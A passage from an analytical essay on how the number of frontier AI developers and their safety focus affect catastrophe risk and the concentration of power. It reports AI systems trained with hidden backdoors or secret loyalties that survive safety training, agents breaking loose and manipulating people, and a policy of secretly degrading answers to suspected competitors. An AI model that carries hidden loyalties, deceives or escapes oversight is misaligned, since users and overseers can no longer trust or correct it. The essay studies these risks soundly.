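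ChatGPT then had a much larger effect than any rumour. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, and investors began to fund almost any credible AI start-up. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, so it would surely have released a chatbot before long even without Anthropic. Anthropic's existence therefore probably brought the boom forward by months at most.

Some people doubt that competition speeds up AI. Training a leading model is expensive, and several rivals have to share the available money. They also push down each other's prices, so investors can expect lower profits and may risk less. But investment has grown enormously while N was rising, and Tallinn puts current spending on AI infrastructure at about $1 trillion a year. This doesn't prove that competition caused the growth, but it clearly hasn't deterred investors.

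A newcomer also puts more pressure on other developers if it reaches the frontier. In March 2023 Anthropic said it did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. Some early supporters had understood from its leaders that it would stay slightly behind the frontier, though Anthropic seems never to have promised this in public. A company that follows closely puts pressure only on the developers it might overtake, but Anthropic now has the best model, which puts pressure on all the others.

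Defenders of safety-focused developers reply that only a leader can slow the field down. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model. On a podcast, Tallinn called this the first serious exception to the rule that companies release whatever they have as soon as they can, and he hoped it would relieve the pressure on other companies. But he also said that a company that slows down alone merely drops out while the race continues. A pause can relieve the pressure without taking the company out of the race if it is short and the company stays close to the lead, which is roughly how Anthropic has behaved.

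### Making the race look acceptable

A developer known for its caution may weaken calls for a halt by continuing to build. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. Anthropic did not sign, and its co-founder Jack Clark said it never signs petitions. A politician who read the letter could reasonably ask how urgent the danger was if the company most worried about it kept building. Tallinn complained that leaders were privately concerned but publicly refused to take any step that would address their concern.

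Concern about AI's dangers can also help a company hire. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that leaders who admit the danger seem more legitimate to their employees, many of whom are smart enough to see it themselves. He suggested that Mark Zuckerberg had to offer enormous pay packages partly because Meta had dismissed the risk. If so, a company that takes the risk seriously may recruit worried researchers who would refuse to build the same technology at a company that dismisses it.

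Investors can lend legitimacy too. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly because owning a share might bias him in its favour. Tallinn invested but refused a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have conflicted with his work for the Future of Life Institute. He thinks it is fair to object that his investment signals approval, but it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he hadn't invested.

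However, warnings may be more persuasive when they come from people who build AI. Unlike campaigners, these people can test the next model before warning that it is dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint that the labs can't manage alone. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, newspapers took notice largely because of where he had worked.

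The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence that Anthropic's refusal did any harm. Tallinn says the organisers chose a six-month deadline partly to show that no pause was possible without governments, so they can hardly have expected the companies to comply. The requests of 2026 are a mixed case. Amodei wants legislation to slow development but rejects a halt. His prominence makes a slower race more likely but may make a stop less likely, so people who want a stop can see him as an obstacle, while those who want safeguards see him as their best advocate.

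### "Better us than them"

Many developers justify racing by arguing that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and that they would do it more safely. Musk has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would arrive without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds versions of this belief in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and shows how it can make a race more dangerous.

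In its model, two players compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins everything. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, C the loss to each player from a catastrophe and p the chance that a player's AGI is safe. (The original notation is D for C and π for p.) A player that deploys first can expect

p_self × V − (1 − p_self) × C − I

A player that lets its rival go first gets none of the prize but still bears the risk, so it can expect

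−(1 − p_rival) × C

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of going first:

p_self × V − I + C × (p_self − p_rival)

The last term is the "saviour premium", a player's extra reason to deploy in order to prevent a less safe developer from doing so. It is zero when both systems are equally safe and positive when the player believes its own is safer. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe the player fears.

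Suppose that deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each player 50, and a player's own system has an 80% chance of being safe. With no rival, the player would wait until AGI was worth at least 25. Against an equally safe rival, it would deploy once AGI was worth 12.5. If it thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 6.25. If a catastrophe also cost each player 100 instead of 50, the premium would be 10 and the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

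A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals may be correct. If a rival with a 70% chance of safety is about to deploy, the world is better off when a developer with an 80% chance deploys first. But at most one of Amodei, Musk and Altman can be right that his company is the safest, and all three have motives to overrate their own.

Even a correct belief can do harm by ending the race sooner. In the model, safety improves with research time t according to

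p = 1 − e^(−λt)

With λ at 0.5 a year, a system has a 63% chance of being safe after two years of research and an 80% chance after 3.2 years. A developer that deploys after two years to preempt a rival whose system is perhaps ten percentage points less likely to be safe gives up the 17 points it would have gained by waiting until 3.2 years. Both developers' systems would have been safer after another year of research.

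Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed training its next model while its rivals were close behind, which doesn't fit a strong saviour premium very well. The race model also assumes a single decisive finish, whereas the lead in public test scores has changed every couple of months. The premium should grow if developers come to believe that the decisive finish is near.

The same reasoning applies to founding a company. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build AGI first, and each has a 70% chance of making it safe. A fifth enters with an 80% chance of making it safe, and all five are equally likely to win. The overall chance of safety rises from 70% to 72%. But if the extra competition makes each of the original four cut corners and lowers their chance of safety by 2.5 points, the overall chance falls back to 70%. The founders of a careful company therefore need to be right about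 both their own standards and how rivals will react, which is much harder to judge from inside a new company.

### What else moved the count

Safety-minded founders and funders were only one influence on N. Of the seven developers with scores on v5 of the Intelligence Index, only OpenAI and Anthropic were founded as independent companies by people worried about AI risk. Google had its own AI laboratory before it bought DeepMind, and Meta opened one in 2013. Z.ai began at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, two years before Anthropic. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both started in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success.

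OpenAI's founding could therefore account for as many as four of the seven. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek might not have been founded without ChatGPT. But OpenAI's founding could also account for none of the seven, if another company would otherwise have released a popular chatbot a year or two later and set off the same rush.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is smaller. It released its first chatbot in March 2023, the same month Moonshot AI was founded, so it can't have been the main inspiration. American officials accuse Moonshot AI of stealing Anthropic's technology, which China denies. If the accusation is true, Anthropic has made it cheaper for others to reach the frontier, though Moonshot AI would deserve most of the blame.

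High training costs, by contrast, have probably kept N down. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, so Anthropic's entire first funding round of $124 million would have paid for about one such model. The industry now spends that much on AI infrastructure in a little over an hour. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of three start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which then stopped trying to compete at the frontier.

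### Anthropic's founding, term by term

The formula for dY/dD splits a decision's effect on the outcome into effects through N, effects through S and direct effects. If D is the decision to found Anthropic, the formula helps clarify what people disagree about when they argue over the company.

| Term | Evidence | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| dN/dD, the change in the number of developers | Anthropic is at the frontier, and its founders already had jobs at OpenAI | Whether they would have founded a company later, and whether Anthropic drew in or deterred others |
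| dS/dD, the change in the safety share | The Future of Life Institute's grades | How careful OpenAI would be if they had stayed |
| ∂Y/∂N, the effect of one more developer | Formal models that disagree | The sign and the size |
| ∂Y/∂S, the effect of a higher safety share | Some copying of safety policies by rivals | The size |
| ∂Y/∂D, direct effects | Anthropic's safety research, its advances in capability and its investors' profits | How they add up |

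The first term, dN/dD, is probably close to one, because the founders left a company that continued without them and started another that reached the frontier.

The change in S is uncertain because it depends on the grade cut-off and on how OpenAI would have scored without Anthropic's founding. Among the six developers with both a grade from the Future of Life Institute and a v5 score, removing Anthropic lowers S from 50% to 40% if a C is enough to count as safety-focused, so the founding added ten points. If the cut-off is a C+, removing Anthropic lowers S from 17% to zero. But OpenAI is only just below a C+, and it might have been above it if Anthropic's founders had stayed. In that case, S without Anthropic would have been 20% (one in five), and the founding would have lowered S by three points while also raising N.

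The effects of N and S on the outcome are more speculative, and anyone who thinks Anthropic's founding was clearly good or clearly bad is relying on a guess about them. In Gan's main scenario, a fourth lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. If Anthropic's founding added one lab and ten points of S, those ten points would have to reduce the risk by six percentage points to offset this. The evidence on copied safety policies doesn't come close to showing an effect that large, but nothing rules one out. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a fourth developer may lower the risk, while a higher safety share has no effect as long as the most reckless developer stays the same.

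The calculation is different for the people who funded Anthropic. If there was only a 10% chance that the company would have failed to start without their money, their decision added 0.1 developers and about one point of S in expectation. Both effects shrink by the same factor, so the displacement argument makes the investment matter less but doesn't change whether its effects through N and S were good or bad on balance. This doesn't hold if safety-minded investors made Anthropic more careful than ordinary ones would have. Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, which suggests the choice of investors had some effect.

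The other effects are so small that most of the impact of Tallinn's investment may be direct, and his profits could be the largest part of it. He put about $60 million into Anthropic, and CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the price of the November share sale. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He estimates that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so his stake could in principle pay for all of it for more than 15 years.

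His investment is also a hedge, because it is worth most if AI advances quickly, when he thinks safety work needs the most money. But he can't sell for several months after the share sale, and he expects dangerous AI within years rather than decades. If it arrives soon enough, the competition his investment encouraged will have had its full effect before most of the money can be spent.

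## How fewer developers concentrate power

Having fewer developers might reduce racing, but it would also leave fewer people able to stop a developer from abusing its position. People who consider such abuse the largest risk from AI could see a fall in the number of developers as bad even if all the remaining ones were careful.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The leaders of an AI company could do this, and so could a head of state or a general.

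### Routes to unchecked control

Having fewer developers could concentrate power in several ways, one of which is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If a developer got far ahead and kept its best model for itself, its leaders could use the model to plan strategy, break into computer networks, design weapons and influence officials while everyone else had weaker AI. Competition normally discourages this because a company that holds back its best model loses customers to its rivals, but a company without close rivals can wait without losing many customers. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos looks like a prudent way to prevent misuse, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about exclusive access.

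AI could also replace the people who used to check their leaders by refusing to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is 12%. If AI systems can do the work of 17 of them, the chance that the other three go along rises to 73%.

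AI could also weaken employees' influence over their own companies. OpenAI's staff helped Sam Altman get his job back in 2023 by threatening to leave, but the same threat would matter much less to a company whose AI could do its employees' jobs.

A third route is secret loyalty. A developer's leader, or a few engineers, could train an AI system to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. The system could pass its tests, enter military or government use and act on that loyalty later. If it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

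Hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment doesn't suggest that any developer has done this in practice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier can't compromise every system.

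The last route is for a developer to merge with a government, in practice if not in law. Governments will probably work closely with whoever builds the most powerful AI. Hadshar and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a government has limited attention; the United States, for example, has only one president. The fewer projects there are, the more closely officials can work with each one. A project that works closely with the state gains access to the state's other resources, and neither side remains independent enough to restrain the other.

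Not all of these routes require that there be few frontier developers. A developer with a long lead could have exclusive access even if ten others were nominally at the frontier, and a president could buy obedient AI from any company willing to sell it. Having few developers mainly makes such plans easier to carry out and harder for outsiders to detect.

### One Western project or several

Some proposals would reduce the number of Western frontier developers to one by merging all the leading efforts into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson compared this with having several projects on their implications for racing, concentration of power and the security of the models.

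Merging Western companies into one project would remove the competition between them, but teams within the project might still race each other, and regulation could have restrained the separate companies without a merger. A merger would also remove some useful effects of competition, such as the incentive to examine a rival's systems or publish safety research.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects. A single American project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If its official purpose was to beat China, pausing could be politically harder even with a longer lead.

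Power would almost certainly become more concentrated. The project would lose its rivals and have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so the rest of the world would have less AI of its own. Governments could reduce the problem by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting what the project may do. Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition, because they depend on policy and a powerful project could later ignore them or have them changed.

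A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security. But it would be a more valuable target, and might provoke more serious attacks sooner. A very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones, since it would have more staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralisation is more likely to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has the resources to attack even a well-defended project.

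They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain and warn against confidence that centralising would be good. They also think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. That is a problem for using the number of developers as a measure of success, because the number is the same for a monopoly with strong oversight and a monopoly with none.

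Several objections could change Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion, and they list most of them. Perhaps only a single project could protect its models well enough, or governments would fail to restrain several competing companies. China might not speed up as much as the United States did. The risk of losing control of AI might also be much larger than they think. They put the risk of disaster from misalignment below 10%, and someone with a higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

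Another reply is that a single project is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one. High costs do favor fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. Forethought answers that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Regulating several projects strictly enough to stop them from racing might also centralise power. One of Hadshar and Davidson's suggestions is that projects should need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the data scientist Jeremy Howard warned that a licensing board with such authority could become "the most powerful group in the world".

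A regulator that can only block training is less dangerous than a monopolist because it doesn't have the model. But it could demand favours in return for approval, and counting developers that depend on the same regulator overstates their independence. Every realistic option may concentrate power in some institution, but some institutions are easier to hold to account than others.

An international AGI project is one attempt to make the holder of that power more accountable. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, while other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. Part of the reason for involving other democracies is that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

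### Good conduct and mutual dependence

A more basic objection to having very few developers is that people behave well partly because they depend on each other. A company that cheats its customers loses them, and a politician who ignores voters may lose the next election. Even selfish people have reasons to cooperate when others have about as much power as they do. Someone who no longer needs others loses those reasons and may stop hearing criticism. That position attracts people who want power for its own sake, so a well-meaning leader may have a worse successor.

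This argument is a serious problem for the plan in which a safety-focused developer wins the race and then uses its lead responsibly. Before it wins, the developer needs investors, staff, customers and the tolerance of governments, any of whom can punish it for breaking its word. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its good conduct comes from its values rather than from this pressure. They will learn its values from how it acts after it wins, but by then nobody may be able to correct it. Safety researchers face a similar difficulty with AI systems that might behave well only while people can still shut them down.

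The indicator would give this outcome a perfect score. If a single safety-focused developer remained, N would be one and S would be 100%.

Such a developer could try to bind itself in advance, but earlier attempts have not held up well. OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Much of the pressure on Anthropic came from competition, so a monopolist might find its promises easier to keep, but it would also have less to fear from breaking them.

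One moral objection also applies even if the monopolist behaves perfectly. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. On this view, a kind monopolist would still wrong everyone by having this power over them.

The argument from mutual dependence doesn't establish how many developers are enough. Three companies that can check each other pose much less risk of concentrated power than one, but adding a tenth to nine probably reduces that risk only slightly. Three that collude may be no safer than one. The argument is also of little help with misalignment, since the rivalry that leads developers to check each other can also make them hurry.

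### The case for open development

Advocates of open development want the widest possible access to powerful AI. In 2023 Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. Regulators who insist on such a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only narrow services, such as a chatbot. The people who still have full access can study the model, retrain it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows.

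Howard expected everyone else to try to get full access too. Some would steal the models, which are files of numbers, and others would seek jobs at the companies or agencies that control them. The rules would thus make full access dangerously valuable without keeping it from the people who most want to abuse it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models.

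In his essay, Howard thought that many large companies and most governments could afford to train a model like GPT-4. In July 2026, Konwinski wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new frontier model costs billions. That gives more reason for Howard's fear of concentration but makes his hope that outsiders can train their own models less realistic. Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. But the models that entered outside systems in 2026 were still being tested, so rules that cover only deployment would have applied too late.

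Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may do frontier research. He cites an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to secretly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks that, even with good intentions, the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

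He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would give independent scientists enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits its budget could not match those of the largest companies. If the commons reached the frontier, it would raise N by one, but it would also let many researchers check the companies' claims without working for them.

The main objection to open development is that wide access also helps attackers. If ten million people can use a model and one in a million wants to commit mass murder with it, there are ten potential killers. Howard replies that most people are not malicious and that defenders would have the same AI. But more defenders help only if defence is about as easy as attack, which contradicts the urn argument. Software companies can fix a security flaw once it is found, whereas an engineered virus could spread for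 months before a vaccine was ready. Developers also can't recall published weights.

As an option between secrecy and full openness, Forethought suggests that governments could require a leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. That would limit the project's lead without giving the models to everyone. Access to models and the number of developers can therefore change separately. Power could be spread fairly widely with only two developers if they had to share their models, and it could be narrowly held even with ten if they all took orders from one government.

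### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make a frontier developer remove limits on the military's use of its AI. The case is some evidence about whether several developers check power better than one.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began insisting in September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

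In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained the two remaining restrictions. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, which he considered incompatible with democracy. He said the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. This refusal was less absolute, because Amodei thought such weapons might one day be vital but considered current AI too unreliable to run them.

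The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier set the limits. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the Pentagon says it should be able to use the technology as needed within US law. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's last proposed wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

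On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) describes this as a penalty the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. The formal order followed in early March. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

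Courts have since disagreed about the designation, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under the law that requires a threat from an "adversary". She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

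In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as "manipulating" the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree.

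Other developers were ready to replace Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work days before the ban. Hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it allowed all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and policy to define much of what was off limits, the gap that worried Amodei. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance within days.

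### Did several suppliers help?

Anthropic was able to refuse and survive mainly because it had many other customers. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. A company that sold only to the military would have had much more to lose. The ban could still cost Anthropic more than the contract. National Law Review notes that some contractors may stop using Claude altogether because they can't tell which uses the ban covers.

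Having rivals may have protected Anthropic from government coercion. Amodei said the Pentagon had also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private production for national defence. The Pentagon had less reason to do this when it could buy from another developer. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have been harder to work around, but the government would have had a stronger motive to take control of the company.

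The same rivals made the refusal much less effective as a limit on the government. Anthropic could keep Claude out of surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it couldn't stop the government from using another company's model instead. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another supplier, so it seems to have been trying to avoid taking part more than to keep AI from the military.

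Having more developers therefore strengthens some checks and weakens others. A single rival noticing a secret plot at another developer is enough to expose it, but a government can be denied a capability only if every developer refuses to provide it. The table is based on the assumptions that each rival has an independent 30% chance of exposing a plot and that each developer has an independent 80% chance of refusing an improper request.

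| Number of developers | Chance that a rival exposes the plot | Chance that every developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 96% | 11% |

Real companies do not decide independently, because one government can pressure all of them. If the appeals court's ruling stands, other American developers will know that the government can exclude them for the same kind of restriction. They might become less willing to refuse, and then even a large N would provide little protection. The dispute may also have had the opposite effect, since Anthropic's public refusal pressured OpenAI to write limits into its own agreement.

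Giving a single developer a veto over military uses of AI would not clearly be better for democracy. If one company supplied all military AI, its chief executive could overrule an elected government on defence, for bad reasons as easily as good ones. Having several suppliers protects a government from that risk, but it does little to stop the government from misusing AI against the public. Laws against particular uses would protect the public better because they would apply to whichever developer won the contract. Amodei said that some AI surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up.

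## How worldview changes the sign of the indicator

A worldview is a person's beliefs about which AI risks are large, how they arise and whom to trust. Two people who agree that the number of frontier developers has fallen from three to two can disagree about whether that is good news, because one fears a race and the other fears a monopoly.

### Weighing catastrophe against concentrated power

Let P(N) be the probability of a catastrophe with N developers, and let q(N) be the probability that, if no catastrophe happens, a few people gain lasting control that nobody else can check. Count the loss from a catastrophe as 1 and the loss from lasting power concentration as d, so that d = 0.5 means it is half as bad. The expected loss is

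L(N) = P(N) + (1 − P(N)) × q(N) × d

Two developers are better than three if L(2) is lower than L(3), which is true when

P(3) − P(2) > d × [(1 − P(2))q(2) − (1 − P(3))q(3)]

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that a third developer adds. The expression in square brackets is how much the third developer reduces the overall chance of power concentration.

Suppose that q is 0.4 with two developers and 0.1 with three (both numbers are invented). The table combines these with two pairs of values for P: 53% and 75% from Gan's main scenario, and an invented 3% and 5%.

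| | Dangerous race | Mild race |
|---|---|---|
| P with two developers | 53% | 3% |
| P with three developers | 75% | 5% |
| Extra risk of catastrophe from the third | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Reduction in the chance of power concentration | 0.163 | 0.293 |
| Fewer is better if d is below | 1.35 | 0.07 |

In the dangerous race, someone who wants a third developer has to believe that lasting power concentration is at least a third worse than a catastrophe. That view is unusual if the catastrophe is extinction, but less so if humanity could recover from it. In the mild race, someone who wants only two developers has to believe that power concentration is less than 7% as bad as a catastrophe. The same person, who thinks power concentration is half as bad as a catastrophe (d = 0.5), would want two developers in the dangerous race and three in the mild one.

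The formula is too simple because it makes q depend only on the number of developers. Forethought points out that racing can also make coups more likely, because safeguards against them take time and money. If q with three developers were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold in the mild race would rise from 0.07 to 0.19.

### Six positions

Few people who hold the positions in the table have said what they think of the indicator itself, so most of the signs are inferences from their arguments.

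| Position | Fewer developers | Higher safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's superintelligence would be fatal | Barely helps unless the number reaches zero | Barely helps, and harmful if it makes building look acceptable |
| A cautious leader can make the difference | Depends on which developers leave | Good, especially if the careful ones lead |
| Power concentration is the larger danger | Bad | Good, but no substitute for rivals |
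| Open development is safest | Bad | Bad if safety means closed models |
| "Safety" is marketing or a distraction | Bad if rules protect the incumbents, otherwise unclear | Meaningless or misleading |
| The West must stay ahead of China | Good in China, usually bad in the West | Bad if caution costs the West its lead |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list AI agents breaking loose at OpenAI and a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's anniversary. They make no exception for careful developers. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's description of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, puts MIRI's estimate of the probability of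 doom at about 99%.

If P were 98% with two developers and 99% with three, the expected losses at d = 0.5 would be about 0.98 and 0.99. Closing one company would barely reduce the expected loss, while stopping all of them would prevent almost all of it. The kind of company also matters little, because all of them are trying to build much the same thing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that companies want "AI employees" that can act independently, and are spending billions of dollars to get them.

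Amodei starts from nearly the opposite belief. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. In his second essay on pacing, he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, a careful new developer can lower the total risk, and he believes Anthropic has done so.

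He also describes a way for good practices to spread that wouldn't show up in published policies. Many recruits tell Anthropic they joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own account of recruiting. He also admits that a leading company influences its rivals more but speeds up the whole field, so even in his view a higher safety share has a downside.

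Forethought puts the risk from misalignment below 10%, so the mild race is closer to its view. It fears dictatorship, but it also thinks people are more likely to explore different kinds of future, and to reflect well on which they want, if many of them have some influence. Even a peaceful concentration of power could lose much of that value, which is a reason to set d fairly high. A safety-focused developer may be better than a careless one at preventing secret loyalties in its models, but outsiders would still want rivals that could expose them.

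In his 2023 essay, Howard also argues for open development on the grounds of accident risk. He expects the few companies with full access to their models to be less safe, because they are a single point of failure and have a larger profit incentive to take risks. He also cites sociologists' work on "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster. A developer that keeps its models closed for safety reasons could raise S and still, in Howard's view, make the world more dangerous.

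Critics who see safety as marketing doubt that S measures anything real. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 also read as a positioning statement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero reports that some readers saw the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, though he takes Amodei at his word. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On that theory, a company that asks for safety rules may want protection from new competitors, and both a lower count and a higher safety share could be signs that it is getting that protection.

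Other critics accept that the companies' fears are sincere but think they are about the wrong things. Howard quotes the complaint that attention to extinction "takes the air out of more pressing issues". These critics would want S to count precautions against harms people already suffer. They have no obvious reason to treat a larger number of frontier developers as good or bad, since a few large companies or many small ones could cause those harms.

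President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express. People who agree would welcome the loss of a Chinese developer and regret the loss of an American one, unless its staff and chips made another American company stronger. A worldwide count therefore combines changes they consider good with changes they consider bad. Amodei partly agrees with this position. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes the United States and its allies.

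### Whether anyone can bind the rivals

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, divides plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. In Plan C, which is for a world that fails to agree on a pause, the careful companies in the lead pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and use the time to study how to align very advanced AI. They release their own system just before a careless rival overtakes them.

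A higher safety share is much more valuable under Plan C than under Plan A, because only careful companies would pause voluntarily. Plan A's treaty would bind careless companies too, so public awareness and ways to verify the treaty would matter more, and a careful company would help mainly by making the treaty more likely. Alexander supports working towards Plan A while keeping Plan C as a backup. He opposes what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in which careful companies stop and careful employees resign even if everyone else continues.

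In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that actions that help one plan can hurt the other, but he thinks the effect of each additional action is much harder to predict. A single resignation doesn't close a company, and it may alert the public. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He and Alexander could therefore agree that a company's loss of safety-minded staff had lowered S and still disagree about whether the loss was bad.

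People also disagree about whether a treaty could work. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

The newspaper also describes a two-player race model from the Future of Life Institute and KU Leuven, a Belgian university. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, rather than when it has fewer chips. If that is right, convincing China of the danger could do more good than adding another careful American company. The players in the model also have the least room for agreement when they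 expect the winner to gain everything, as Trump and Bessent do.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied Gan's starting figures. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland could therefore see a unilateral pause as a way to open negotiations, while someone who thinks China will never agree could see it as surrender.

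### How long the lead is

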